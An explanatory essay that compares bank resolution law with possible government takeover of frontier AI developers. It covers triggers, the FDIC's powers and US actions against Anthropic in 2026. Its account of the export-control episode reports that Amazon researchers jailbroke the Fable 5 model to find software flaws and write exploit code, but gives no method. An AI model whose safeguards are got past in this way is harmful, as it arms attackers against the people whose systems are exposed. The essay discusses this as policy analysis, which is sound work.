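# Bank resolution regimes as a template for planned state takeover of AI developers

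## What a bank resolution regime is and why it is proposed for AI

A bank resolution regime is a body of law that settles in advance what has to go wrong before the state takes control of a failing bank, which public body acts, what plan it follows and who pays. Resolution means that a public authority takes control of a failing firm and keeps its vital functions running while owners and creditors bear the losses. Most large economies adopted such laws after the 2008 financial crisis, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, maintains the international standard for them. According to the FSB's *2025 Resolution Report* (2026), resolution aims to deal with a failed institution in an orderly way, without exposing taxpayers to its losses or interrupting services that the wider economy needs.

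A few writers on AI policy have begun to borrow from these laws for frontier AI developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models. Their proposals are easier to understand once one knows why banks needed a special law for failure.

### Why banks do not go through ordinary bankruptcy

In the United States, a company that cannot pay its debts normally files for bankruptcy itself. The filing stops creditors from collecting, and a court oversees the process. Under Chapter 7 of the Bankruptcy Code, a trustee sells the company's assets and pays creditors in order of rank. Under Chapter 11, the company keeps operating while it negotiates a debt restructuring plan with its creditors. Either procedure can take years. Zhang (2026), in *Too Scared to Use*, gives two reasons why American law applies bankruptcy to almost every kind of private business but not to banks.

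Banks are vulnerable to runs because depositors can ask for their money on any day, and the bank has lent most of it out. In the half century or so before 1933, unwinding a failed bank took about six years, and depositors recovered only a fraction of their money. Anyone who knew this had good reason to withdraw everything at the first rumour of trouble, and enough withdrawals could cause the trouble depositors feared. A bank's failure also hurt its borrowers. The bank stopped all business at once, and local firms lost a lender who knew their reputation and their market, knowledge that does not pass easily to a bank in another town. Roughly nine thousand American banks failed in the four years before Congress created the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) in 1933 to insure deposits.

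Since then banks have had their own procedure. The agency that granted the bank's charter closes it and hands it to a receiver, nearly always the FDIC. In receivership, an official takes legal control of a failed firm, replaces its managers, settles claims, and sells or closes it. Conservatorship also gives an official legal control, but the official runs the firm with the aim of preserving it. The US government put the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac into conservatorship in September 2008. Courts play only a small part in bank receiverships. The FDIC must normally choose the option that costs its insurance fund least, which most often means selling the failed bank's assets and deposits to a healthy one. Zhang counts 2,496 such sales among some 3,500 failures since 1933. If the FDIC needs more time to find a buyer for a large or complicated bank, it can charter a bridge bank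 to carry on the failed bank's contracts in the meantime. If nobody makes a workable bid, the FDIC pays out the insured deposits and sells the assets itself.

The agency typically takes over a failed bank on a Friday evening and reopens it on Monday morning, often under another bank's name. It can work this quickly partly because it has had so much practice, with at least one bank failing in all but five years since 1933.

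### 2008 and the laws that followed

These powers covered only the insured bank. The FDIC's *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024) notes that before 2010 the agency could not take over a bank's parent company or the parent's other businesses. Much of the trouble in 2008 arose in firms the FDIC could not take over, so the government had to choose, case by case, between an improvised rescue and an ordinary bankruptcy whose effects nobody could contain.

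In 2008, US authorities rescued some failing financial firms and let another go bankrupt. In March, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent $12.9 billion to the securities firm Bear Stearns, and the Federal Reserve agreed to buy $30 billion of the firm's assets so that it could be sold. In September, the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, and panic spread through the markets. Within days, the authorities began to rescue the insurer AIG, which had almost $1 trillion in assets and more than 76 million customers. That support eventually included $40 billion of government capital. Congress then authorized up to $700 billion to buy troubled assets, and the Treasury paid out $443.5 billion of it.

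AIG and most of the other firms repaid their loans with interest, and the net lifetime cost of the Treasury's programme was about $31 billion. People were angry less about the final cost than about the owners having kept the profits in good years while the public bore the risk of losses.

Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. Title I requires the largest banks to write a living will, or resolution plan, which describes in advance how the firm could be wound down or taken over without wider damage. This plan, required by section 165(d), has to work under ordinary bankruptcy law. Title II, the orderly liquidation authority, is the fallback. It lets the FDIC take over a failing financial company, including its parent company, when bankruptcy would endanger financial stability. A Treasury credit line can keep the firm supplied with cash, and if the firm's assets do not cover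 the repayment, a levy on other financial companies makes up the difference. As Zhang describes, the Act also barred the Federal Reserve from using its emergency lending powers for a single firm outside a widely available programme.

The United Kingdom had acted first, giving the Bank of England a special regime for failing banks in its Banking Act 2009. In October 2011 the FSB adopted its *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes*, twelve features that every such regime should have, and the leaders of the G20 countries endorsed them the next month. The European Union followed in 2014 with the Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive, which requires each member state to give a public authority the power to resolve failing banks. The FSB (2024) has added annexes on insurers and clearing houses but has not changed the 2011 text, and most of its member jurisdictions now have bank laws that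 match it.

### The parts of a regime

The statutes differ a good deal in detail, but they share a set of working parts.

- A trigger is a condition fixed in advance that permits or requires the state to act.
- The plan is the living will. Under Dodd-Frank the bank writes the Title I plan, and the FDIC separately prepares its own plans for using Title II.
- A firm has to be in a fit state for the plan to work, and resolvability is the name for how ready it is to be taken over without its vital functions stopping. Preparation can include ring-fencing, which means legally and operationally separating one part of a group so that it can stand alone.
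- The point of entry is the company in the group that the authority actually seizes. Single point of entry puts only the top holding company into resolution while its subsidiaries keep operating; multiple point of entry resolves separate parts of the group separately, often through different national authorities.
- A stay is a legal pause on counterparties' rights to terminate contracts or seize collateral because a firm has entered resolution.
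- Instruments of loss and control decide who pays and who commands. In a bail-in the authority writes off a firm's debt or turns it into shares, so that creditors and not taxpayers recapitalize it. A common safeguard is "no creditor worse off", the rule that nobody may lose more in resolution than they would have lost in ordinary insolvency. A golden share, familiar from privatized companies more than from banks, carries special votes or vetoes out of proportion to its economic value, and a state usually holds it.
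- The resolution authority is the public body that the law names to carry out a resolution, such as the FDIC or, in the euro area, the Single Resolution Board.
- Cross-border agreements commit authorities in different countries to work from one plan, so that none of them grabs the local assets of a failing group for its own creditors.

The FDIC has described how it would use these parts together on one of the eight American banks that count as globally systemic. Two federal bodies would recommend a takeover, and the Treasury Secretary would decide after consulting the President. The FDIC would then become receiver of only the top holding company. It would move the subsidiaries into a bridge company, a temporary firm set up to hold the parts of a failed firm worth keeping. The shareholders and the holding company's unsecured creditors would remain in the receivership with claims on any value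 left. New people would replace the most senior managers. The subsidiaries would keep serving customers, and a stay would prevent trading partners from cancelling their financial contracts. The FDIC would then sell, shrink or close some businesses and return the rest to private owners. It expects the whole process to take nine months or longer.

### The same parts for an AI developer

The proposal for AI is that a government should set up the same arrangements in advance, so that it would not have to improvise if it took control of a frontier developer. A law would set the triggers for a takeover and name the authority responsible. The developer would keep a current plan and organize its companies, contracts and computer systems so that outsiders could take over.

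Suppose a developer's managers refuse to halt work on a model that the government has strong grounds to think is dangerous. On a Friday evening, the authority takes over the parent company and replaces those managers. It secures the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The dangerous model stays off, but on Monday the company's older models are still running for the hospitals and software firms that rely on them. No statute provides for any of this. A large difference from the case of a bank is that the company might be in excellent financial health.

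Nobody seems to have published a full design for an AI resolution regime, though several people have proposed parts of one. The closest is Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, which adapts six tools of bank regulation to frontier AI. The bank's living will becomes a set of "AI retirement and emergency shutdown plans", which commit a developer in advance to ways of safely interrupting or retiring a dangerous model. Writing these plans would also reveal hidden dependencies before a crisis. Mehta would place the heaviest duties on Systemically Important AI Institutions, the developers whose failure or compromise would do the widest damage. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also suggests obligations that grow with a company's systemic importance, and cites as a model the international rules on big banks' loss-absorbing capacity and resolvability. An article in Lawfare proposes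 a scheme modeled on how the FDIC charges banks for deposit insurance. If one AI firm caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other firms would cover the rest, in shares based on how risky each of them is.

Mehta's plans resemble a resolution regime but are not one, because they are for switching off a model and leave the company under the same management. Mehta also acknowledges that the comparison with banking has limits. Regulators have no balance sheet of AI capability to audit, no market reprices a laboratory's risk from day to day, and no central bank can provide system-wide emergency help if a misaligned model spreads. A public body with this much power over AI laboratories could also become a danger itself, for instance by demanding back doors or punishing companies that had fallen out of political favour. Mehta's remedies include judicial review, strict limits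 on how the state may use the data it collects, and powers that lapse unless the legislature renews them.

The best argument for building the full regime anyway is that governments are already making such decisions without one. When US officials restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026, the agencies and companies involved appear to have "improvised a decision process in real time", according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. The same essay points out that a direct takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law that would be hard to settle quickly. That is a reason to settle them beforehand, which is roughly the lesson Congress drew from Bear Stearns and Lehman. Legislators have mostly not done this work yet. Many want a "kill switch" for AI, but Frazier (2026) objects in *Who,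 If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear who would pull it, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The companies would struggle to dismiss the question as far-fetched, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all appealed for strict limits on the same day, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported at the start of December in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

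The most serious doubt is whether governments would dare to use such a regime in a crisis. Banking authorities have spent some fifteen years preparing these tools and have yet to use them on a very large bank. When banks failed in the spring of 2023, American and Swiss regulators set aside their resolution plans and turned to guarantees and rescues. Zhang thinks this was predictable, because an official facing a panic, with lobbyists calling and millions of jobs at stake, will not use a tool that nobody has tried. Martin Gruenberg, then chairman of the FDIC, conceded that until the agency successfully resolves a big American bank, "there will be questions as to whether it can be done" (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). Zhang suggests practising on somewhat smaller institutions, but it is hard to see an equivalent for AI, which has only a handful of frontier developers and no record of routine failures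 to learn from. Preparation would still have some value even if governments did not dare to use the regime. The FDIC reports that planning has led big banks to simplify their structures and has given regulators information about the links between firms that they could not get elsewhere.

No country appears to have enacted a resolution regime for AI developers. The closest law in force is probably the EU's AI Act, which, as Mehta notes, requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them and report serious incidents. These duties are supervisory and include no plan for running the company. In the United States, the discussion has drawn on a different part of finance. Claims Journal (2026) reported in July that the White House was weighing an independent AI regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers police themselves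 under federal oversight, after technology executives complained that recent government moves had been ad hoc. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes an emergency power for the government to intervene when a threat outpaces existing safety standards, subject to prompt court review. That comes a little closer to a trigger for resolution, but Congress has not enacted it.

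## How governments can take control of AI developers today

No country has a resolution law for AI developers, so a government that wants to control one has to use powers written for other purposes. In the United States these include export controls, procurement rules, defence production law and sanctions. They apply to particular things, such as an export, a purchase or a payment, but not to the company as a whole. Some writers on AI policy still expect officials to end up directing AI developers by combining these powers with contracts, security rules and informal requests, which they call "soft nationalization". The owners keep their shares and the managers keep their jobs, but the government has a growing say in what the company may release and to whom. In 2026 the United States moved some way in that direction, mostly in its dealings with Anthropic.

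### The export-control directive of 12 June 2026

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released one model in two versions on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity work.

On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had got around the safeguards (known as jailbreaking). Axios recounts what followed in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing a "national security threat" without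 further details. A letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable. The law firm Spencer Fane, in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), writes instead that the 90-minute deadline came with the letter, but Anthropic says the letter's order took effect immediately.

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets Commerce tell a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports, without public rulemaking. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either version, inside or outside the United States. Americans could in principle have kept using both versions, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched them off for every customer. Its older models stayed available.

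Commerce cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule against exports that might serve military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that Commerce never specified which military-intelligence uses it meant.

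The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks likened the result of the jailbreak to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the researchers had only got Fable to find some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When the company ran the same tasks on weaker models, several found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. Katie Moussouris, a security executive Anthropic shared the report with, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. More than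 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

Anthropic had an interest in its own test results, but the government has published no evidence against them. The public record supports the company's position on the narrow question of whether this jailbreak gave attackers anything new. It is harder to judge whether officials acted unreasonably that Friday, because a source they trusted had warned them and the developer would not pause. Commerce's under secretary for export controls later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

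On 26 June Commerce relaxed the order to let a list of approved organizations, and Anthropic's foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange Anthropic promised to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on protocols for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. It had also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered the company no notice, hearing or appeal.

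It is doubtful whether Commerce had the power to do this. A customer who uses Fable over the internet sends a prompt and receives an answer, and the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. Commerce had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under the export rules, which suggests they did not already cover it. The best argument for Commerce is probably distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a large number of answers and so acquires some of the original model's capability. The Harvard essay casts doubt on this argument, because the export rules do not treat showing compiled software to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a patient engineer could reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier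 AI*, finds the legal framework at least plausible, partly because dangerous outputs might themselves count as controlled technology. One customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Such a suit is difficult because Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the usual court review of agency action.

Even on the broadest reading, the directive controlled only who could use the models. Anthropic kept the weights and its managers, and a developer with an all-American staff could presumably have kept running the same model internally. Rozenshtein adds that a ban on foreign employees may shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The FDIC also prefers to act on a Friday evening, but it aims to restore service to a failed bank's customers by Monday. Nobody in the government had a duty to restore service to Fable's customers, who waited 18 days.

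### The supply-chain-risk designation

Anthropic was already in court against another part of the government. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). At the end of February 2026, the President and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced they were cutting the company off from government work. The Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets officials exclude a supplier from sensitive purchases if they think someone could use its products for sabotage or spying.

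The Pentagon made the designation under two statutes, which Anthropic's appeal brief treats separately (Anthropic, 2026). A federal judge in California blocked the designation under the first, a defence procurement law, on 26 March, and ruled for Anthropic again in August. A challenge under the second, which covers procurement across the government, goes to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court accepted that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

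In early rulings, the California court blocked a wider government ban on Anthropic's technology, but the Washington court left the Pentagon's designation under the second statute in force. Judge Rita Lin in California criticized the Pentagon in a 43-page ruling, while the three judges in Washington were far more sympathetic to the government, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). After Anthropic's second victory in California, the government told the Washington court that the two designations were distinct actions, so losing one did not undo the other, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

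The designation is of little use for a takeover. It marks a developer as too dangerous for the government to buy from, which can reduce its revenue and frighten customers who also work for the Pentagon, but the developer can still train whatever it likes and sell it to everyone else.

### Voluntary access before release

Ten days before the export directive, President Trump signed an order that relied on cooperation. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials. The order states that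 it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

A developer may therefore decline. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists this among the order's possible gaps, along with overly narrow criteria and a review too short to find the risks. But the export directive made declining look risky. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it did not receive approval for a broad release until 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The center persistently criticizes the administration, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the other side of politics, had reached much the same view in June.

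The framework that was supposed to fill in the details was reportedly ready in early August, but according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the administration had still not published it by mid-October. Five senators had meanwhile asked what standard justifies restricting a model, which laws the administration relies on and how a company can contest a decision (Spencer Fane, *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, 2026). A resolution statute would have to answer roughly the same questions.

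"De facto licensing" seems a fair description of how large American developers now release models with advanced cyber capabilities. It gives the government much less control than a takeover would, because officials have no release to block if a developer keeps a dangerous model for its own research.

### Defence production and emergency economic powers

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President require a company to accept government orders and fill them ahead of other customers, and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. In March 2020 the first Trump administration used it to order General Motors to make ventilators. The Act also lets the President collect information from industry. President Biden used this power in a 2023 executive order that required AI developers to report on their largest training runs. President Trump rescinded the order in January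 2025.

In principle the government might use a priority order to demand a copy of a model, or computing time for its own work, though it is untested whether model weights are a "material" that it can order in this way. The Act is better suited to making a company produce something than to making it stop, and it gives no official the power to dismiss the board or run the firm. The original version allowed the President to requisition certain property in return for compensation, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 1952, without relying on a statute, President Truman ordered the Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court held that he had no authority to do so. Even under Truman's plan, the companies' own presidents were to keep managing the mills on the government's behalf.

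Emergency economic powers would not let the government confiscate an American developer's weights. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the President can declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, and can then block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreigner has an interest. The Act might therefore apply to an AI developer with a foreign investor or customer. The Treasury already uses these powers to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But the Act exempts "informational materials", and according to the Harvard essay, a model and its answers arguably fall under that exemption. The government can freeze property under the Act for years, but it does not become the owner. It can confiscate property only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreigners who took part.

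Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, British ministers can make emergency regulations to requisition or confiscate property, with or without compensation, if a serious emergency is under way or imminent and existing law is not enough. The regulations lapse after 30 days. They could plausibly cover model weights and data centres, but the Act contains no plan for running an AI company afterwards, and ministers appear never to have used these powers.

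### Ordinary bankruptcy

Of these American procedures, only bankruptcy has an established way to put a new person in charge of a company and everything it owns. In a Chapter 7 liquidation, a trustee takes over from the start. In a Chapter 11 restructuring, the managers normally stay, but the court can replace them with a trustee for reasons such as fraud or gross mismanagement.

When an AI developer files for bankruptcy, nearly all its property enters the estate, the pool of assets used to pay creditors. The estate would include the model weights, the code, the chips the company owns, its cash and its rights under contracts. Rented computing power belongs to the cloud provider, so the estate receives only the company's right to use it and must pay to keep using it.

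Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code allows a sale of these assets outside the ordinary course of business, after notice and a hearing. The seller usually looks for the highest or otherwise best bid, and the buyer can take the assets free of most old claims. Section 365 covers contracts that both sides still have to perform. The estate can keep such a contract if it makes up any missed payments, and can usually transfer it to the buyer even if the contract forbids this. Some limits on these transfers matter for AI. Many courts will not allow the transfer of a non-exclusive patent or copyright licence without the owner's consent, and researchers can refuse to work for the buyer.

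Builder.ai shows how quickly an AI company can become insolvent. The London firm, which had Microsoft among its backers, sold an AI-assisted service for building apps. In May 2025, after it had sharply lowered its sales figures, a lender took about $37 million from its accounts and left it too little to keep operating. It entered insolvency proceedings, and its American arm filed under Chapter 7. Its largest creditors included Amazon and Microsoft, which it owed for cloud computing. Builder.ai was far from the frontier, and its collapse mainly hurt its staff, customers and creditors. A frontier developer could be just as dependent on a few lenders and cloud providers, and its model weights would still exist after it ran out of money.

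### When the main asset is dangerous to sell

A bankrupt developer's most valuable asset might be a model that can break into well-defended computer systems. Serious bidders would want to test the model before bidding, and each test would give another group of people access to it. Some bidders would probably pay extra for its ability to break into systems. The safest outcome might be to delete the weights or hand them to the government, but the trustee's job is to get value for the creditors, who would receive nothing from either option unless the state bought them out.

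The law offers some protection. Bankruptcy does not stop regulators from enforcing safety rules, and export controls and foreign-investment review would still apply to a sale. In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), which concerned sites contaminated with toxic waste oil, the Supreme Court held that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of laws that protect the public from identified hazards. A court might well extend this to model weights, but it would need a relevant safety law to apply, and legislators have passed few.

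No official has the job of securing every copy of the weights on the first day, keeping the harmless models running for customers who depend on them, and turning down the highest bid if the bidder cannot be trusted. Someone would also have to pay for this work while the case lasts. Bankruptcy does not help with a dangerous developer that pays its bills, since creditors can generally force a company into bankruptcy only when it has stopped paying them.

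The American powers compare as follows.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | What is controlled | Court review | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | Risk to national security or of military-intelligence use abroad | Commerce Department | Foreign nationals' access to named models | Narrow; mainly whether Commerce exceeded its powers | None fixed; withdrawn after 18 days in June 2026 |
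| Supply-chain-risk designation | Risk of sabotage or spying through a supplier's products | Defense Secretary, or another agency head under the wider law | Government purchases | Yes; different courts for the two statutes | None fixed in Anthropic's case |
| Executive Order 14409 | Advanced cyber capabilities | NSA director designates models; developers choose whether to take part | Early access and the choice of first users | No right to sue under the order | Up to 30 days of access per model |
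| Defense Production Act | National defence needs | President and delegated agencies | Orders, supplies and information | Yes, in federal court | Set by the order; Congress must periodically renew the Act |
| IEEPA | Declared emergency over a largely foreign threat | President, usually acting through the Treasury | Transactions with a foreign interest | Yes, but courts usually defer | One year, renewable |
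| Ordinary bankruptcy | A filing by the company, or by creditors it has stopped paying | Bankruptcy court | The company's property and contracts | A court supervises throughout | When the court closes the case |

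## Triggers: when the state may step in

Resolution has to begin earlier than ordinary bankruptcy, while the firm still has functions worth preserving, and often against its owners' wishes, so bank law has to define when the state may step in. American law uses a capital ratio for insured banks and a decision by senior officials for large financial groups. The EU has a three-part test that relies mostly on judgment.

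### Prompt corrective action

Capital is roughly the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners, so losses use it up before they reach depositors. Since 1991, American regulators have had to take harsher steps as a bank's capital shrinks, a procedure known as prompt corrective action. The FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022) lists five capital categories and the ratios that separate them. Some ratios compare capital with assets weighted by risk, while the leverage ratio uses total assets. The table gives two of the four main ratios. A bank that falls short on any of the four drops a category.

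| Category | Total risk-based ratio | Leverage ratio | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 5% or more | No payout that would leave the bank undercapitalized |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | The same, with limits on some deposits |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | No dividends, limits on growth, a recovery plan within about 45 days |
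| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | At least one stronger measure, such as a forced share sale or new managers |
| Critically undercapitalized | Not used | Not used; tangible equity is 2% of total assets or less | Normally a receiver or conservator within 90 days |

The U.S. Code gives the regulator some discretion over critically undercapitalized banks. Within the 90 days, it may choose another course if the FDIC agrees and it records why that would work better. That choice lapses after a further 90 days unless the regulator renews it. The regulator must appoint a receiver if the bank is still critically undercapitalized, on average, during the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it first became so. The only exception is for a bank that is solvent, is following its recovery plan, is profitable or improving, and is reducing its share of bad loans. The heads of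 both agencies must also certify that they do not expect the bank to fail.

If regulators find a bank unsafe or unsound, after giving it notice and a chance for a hearing, they can treat it as one category worse than its capital ratios would place it. They cannot use this power to move a bank into the critical category, so only the bank's capital ratio can start the 90-day period. The agency that chartered a bank can also close it on other grounds, such as a lack of cash.

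### The Title II process

No ratio obliges anyone to use Title II. The U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination* section requires a written recommendation from two bodies, the Federal Reserve Board and the FDIC board, each by a vote of two-thirds of the members then serving. (The Securities and Exchange Commission votes in place of the FDIC if the firm is mainly a securities dealer, and the director of the Federal Insurance Office must approve if it is mainly an insurer.) The Treasury Secretary then consults the President and must find that:

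- the company is in default or in danger of default;
- its failure under ordinary law would seriously harm American financial stability;
- no viable private alternative would prevent the default;
- the effect on creditors, shareholders and trading partners is appropriate, given what is at stake for financial stability;
- a takeover would avoid or reduce the harm, taking into account the cost to the Treasury and any encouragement to future risk-taking;
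- a federal regulator has ordered the company to convert any debt that is subject to such an order into shares;
- the company is a "financial company" as the law defines it.

"In danger of default" covers four situations: a bankruptcy filing is likely soon, losses will probably wipe out nearly all the capital, debts exceed assets, or the company probably cannot pay its bills.

If the company's board consents, the Secretary appoints the FDIC as receiver. If it refuses, the Secretary files a sealed petition with the federal district court in Washington, and the company can oppose it at a confidential hearing. Anyone who recklessly reveals the petition risks up to five years in prison, presumably because a leak could start a run. The judge reviews only two of the seven findings, that the company is in danger of default and that it is a financial company, and can reject them only if they are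 "arbitrary and capricious", a test that favours the government. If the judge has not ruled within 24 hours, the petition succeeds automatically. If the judge rejects it, the Secretary can amend it and file again at once. The company can appeal, but no court can suspend the takeover during the appeal.

Most of the accountability comes after the appointment. The Secretary must notify congressional leaders within 24 hours, the FDIC must publish a report within 60 days, and Congress's auditors review the decision. The receivership ends after three years. It can be extended by up to two more years, and beyond that only to finish lawsuits.

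These triggers do not cover AI developers. To count as a financial company, a firm must earn at least 85% of its revenue from financial activities, unless it is a bank holding company or the Federal Reserve already supervises it. The four kinds of danger are also all financial, and a developer whose success makes it dangerous may have plenty of money.

### The European test

Article 32 of the Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive allows an authority to put a bank into resolution only if three conditions hold. The bank must be failing or likely to fail. There must be no reasonable prospect that private measures or supervisory action would prevent the failure in time. Resolution must also be necessary in the public interest, meaning that it would serve aims such as keeping critical functions running and protecting depositors better than ordinary insolvency would.

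*Resolution process* (2026), from the Single Resolution Board (SRB), describes the steps for banks under the SRB's authority. The European Central Bank and the SRB decide whether a bank is failing. If it is, and private and supervisory measures are exhausted and the public interest requires resolution, the SRB draws up a resolution scheme. The European Commission endorses the scheme or objects to it, and the EU's Council of ministers decides some objections. The national authority then carries out the scheme. A failing bank that does not meet the public-interest condition goes into ordinary winding-up.

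A reform in force since 10 May 2026 widens that condition. According to the European Parliament's *Early intervention measures, conditions for resolution and funding of resolution action (BRRD3)*, authorities should now consider disruption to regional as well as national economies, so more small and medium-sized banks can meet the condition. Member states have until May 2028 to adopt the reform.

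The directive recognizes four grounds for treating a bank as failing. Two are also on the American list: its debts exceed its assets, or it cannot pay what it owes. The third is a need for exceptional public support. The fourth is an actual or expected breach of the conditions for keeping its licence, serious enough to justify withdrawing it. Heavy losses are only one example of such a breach, so a solvent bank can also count as failing. This fourth ground is probably the closest bank law comes to a trigger for a solvent AI developer. But frontier developers have no such licence to lose, so legislators would have to create one or write equivalent conditions into the resolution law.

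In *Failing or likely to fail*, Primerano (2019) criticizes the first condition as worded too loosely, citing the Latvian bank ABLV as an example. In February 2018 an American money-laundering accusation set off withdrawals from ABLV, and the European Central Bank declared both the bank and its Luxembourg subsidiary failing or likely to fail. A Luxembourg court then refused to put the subsidiary into liquidation.

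### Numbers and judgment

A bank can tell when it is approaching a numeric trigger, which gives it a reason to raise capital early. A regulator under pressure from the bank's lobbyists can also reply that the law leaves no choice. But a bank can be in trouble well before its capital falls. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has pointed this out since the 1990s, and the failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank in March 2023 confirmed it.

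At the end of 2022 Silicon Valley Bank's parent had a core capital ratio of 12%, above the average for banks of its size, and Signature's was 10%. Both failed within three months, at an estimated cost to the deposit insurance fund of $22.5 billion. The GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) describes other warning signs instead: rapid growth and heavy reliance on uninsured deposits, which customers tend to withdraw at the first sign of trouble. Between 2019 and 2021 Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew by 198% and Signature's by 134%, against 33% for the typical peer.

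Supervisors had noticed many of these problems and had been writing to both banks about them since 2018. The Federal Reserve began an informal enforcement action against Silicon Valley Bank in July 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed eight months later. The FDIC took its first enforcement action against Signature the day before the bank closed. The capital trigger did not detect the danger, and the supervisors who did had no deadline for acting on it.

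The GAO wants Congress to add triggers based on factors such as interest-rate risk, concentrated assets and poor management. It reported that Congress had not acted on the recommendation by February 2026. FDIC officials warned that the factors behind past crises might not matter in the next one. This objection is even more serious for AI, because there is no past AI crisis to learn from.

The GAO also asked the Federal Reserve to set measurable criteria for when examiners should turn a concern into an enforcement action. Federal Reserve officials had defended their existing procedures, arguing that specific criteria could limit examiners when new risks emerge. The Federal Reserve accepted the recommendation but was still reviewing its procedures in August 2026.

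Firms also manipulate numbers. Banks have chosen favourable assumptions when calculating the risk of their assets, and the international Basel rules now stop a bank's own models from reducing its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the standard figure. Officials can adjust their judgment to such tactics, but Zhang warns that they may lose their nerve in a panic.

The timetable may be the most useful part of prompt corrective action for AI. Nobody has an equivalent of the 2% ratio for a dangerous model, but a law can still require officials to act by a set date or sign a statement explaining why they have not. If examiners had been required to sign such a statement about Silicon Valley Bank every 90 days, they would have found it harder to put off acting.

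### Which companies a law should cover

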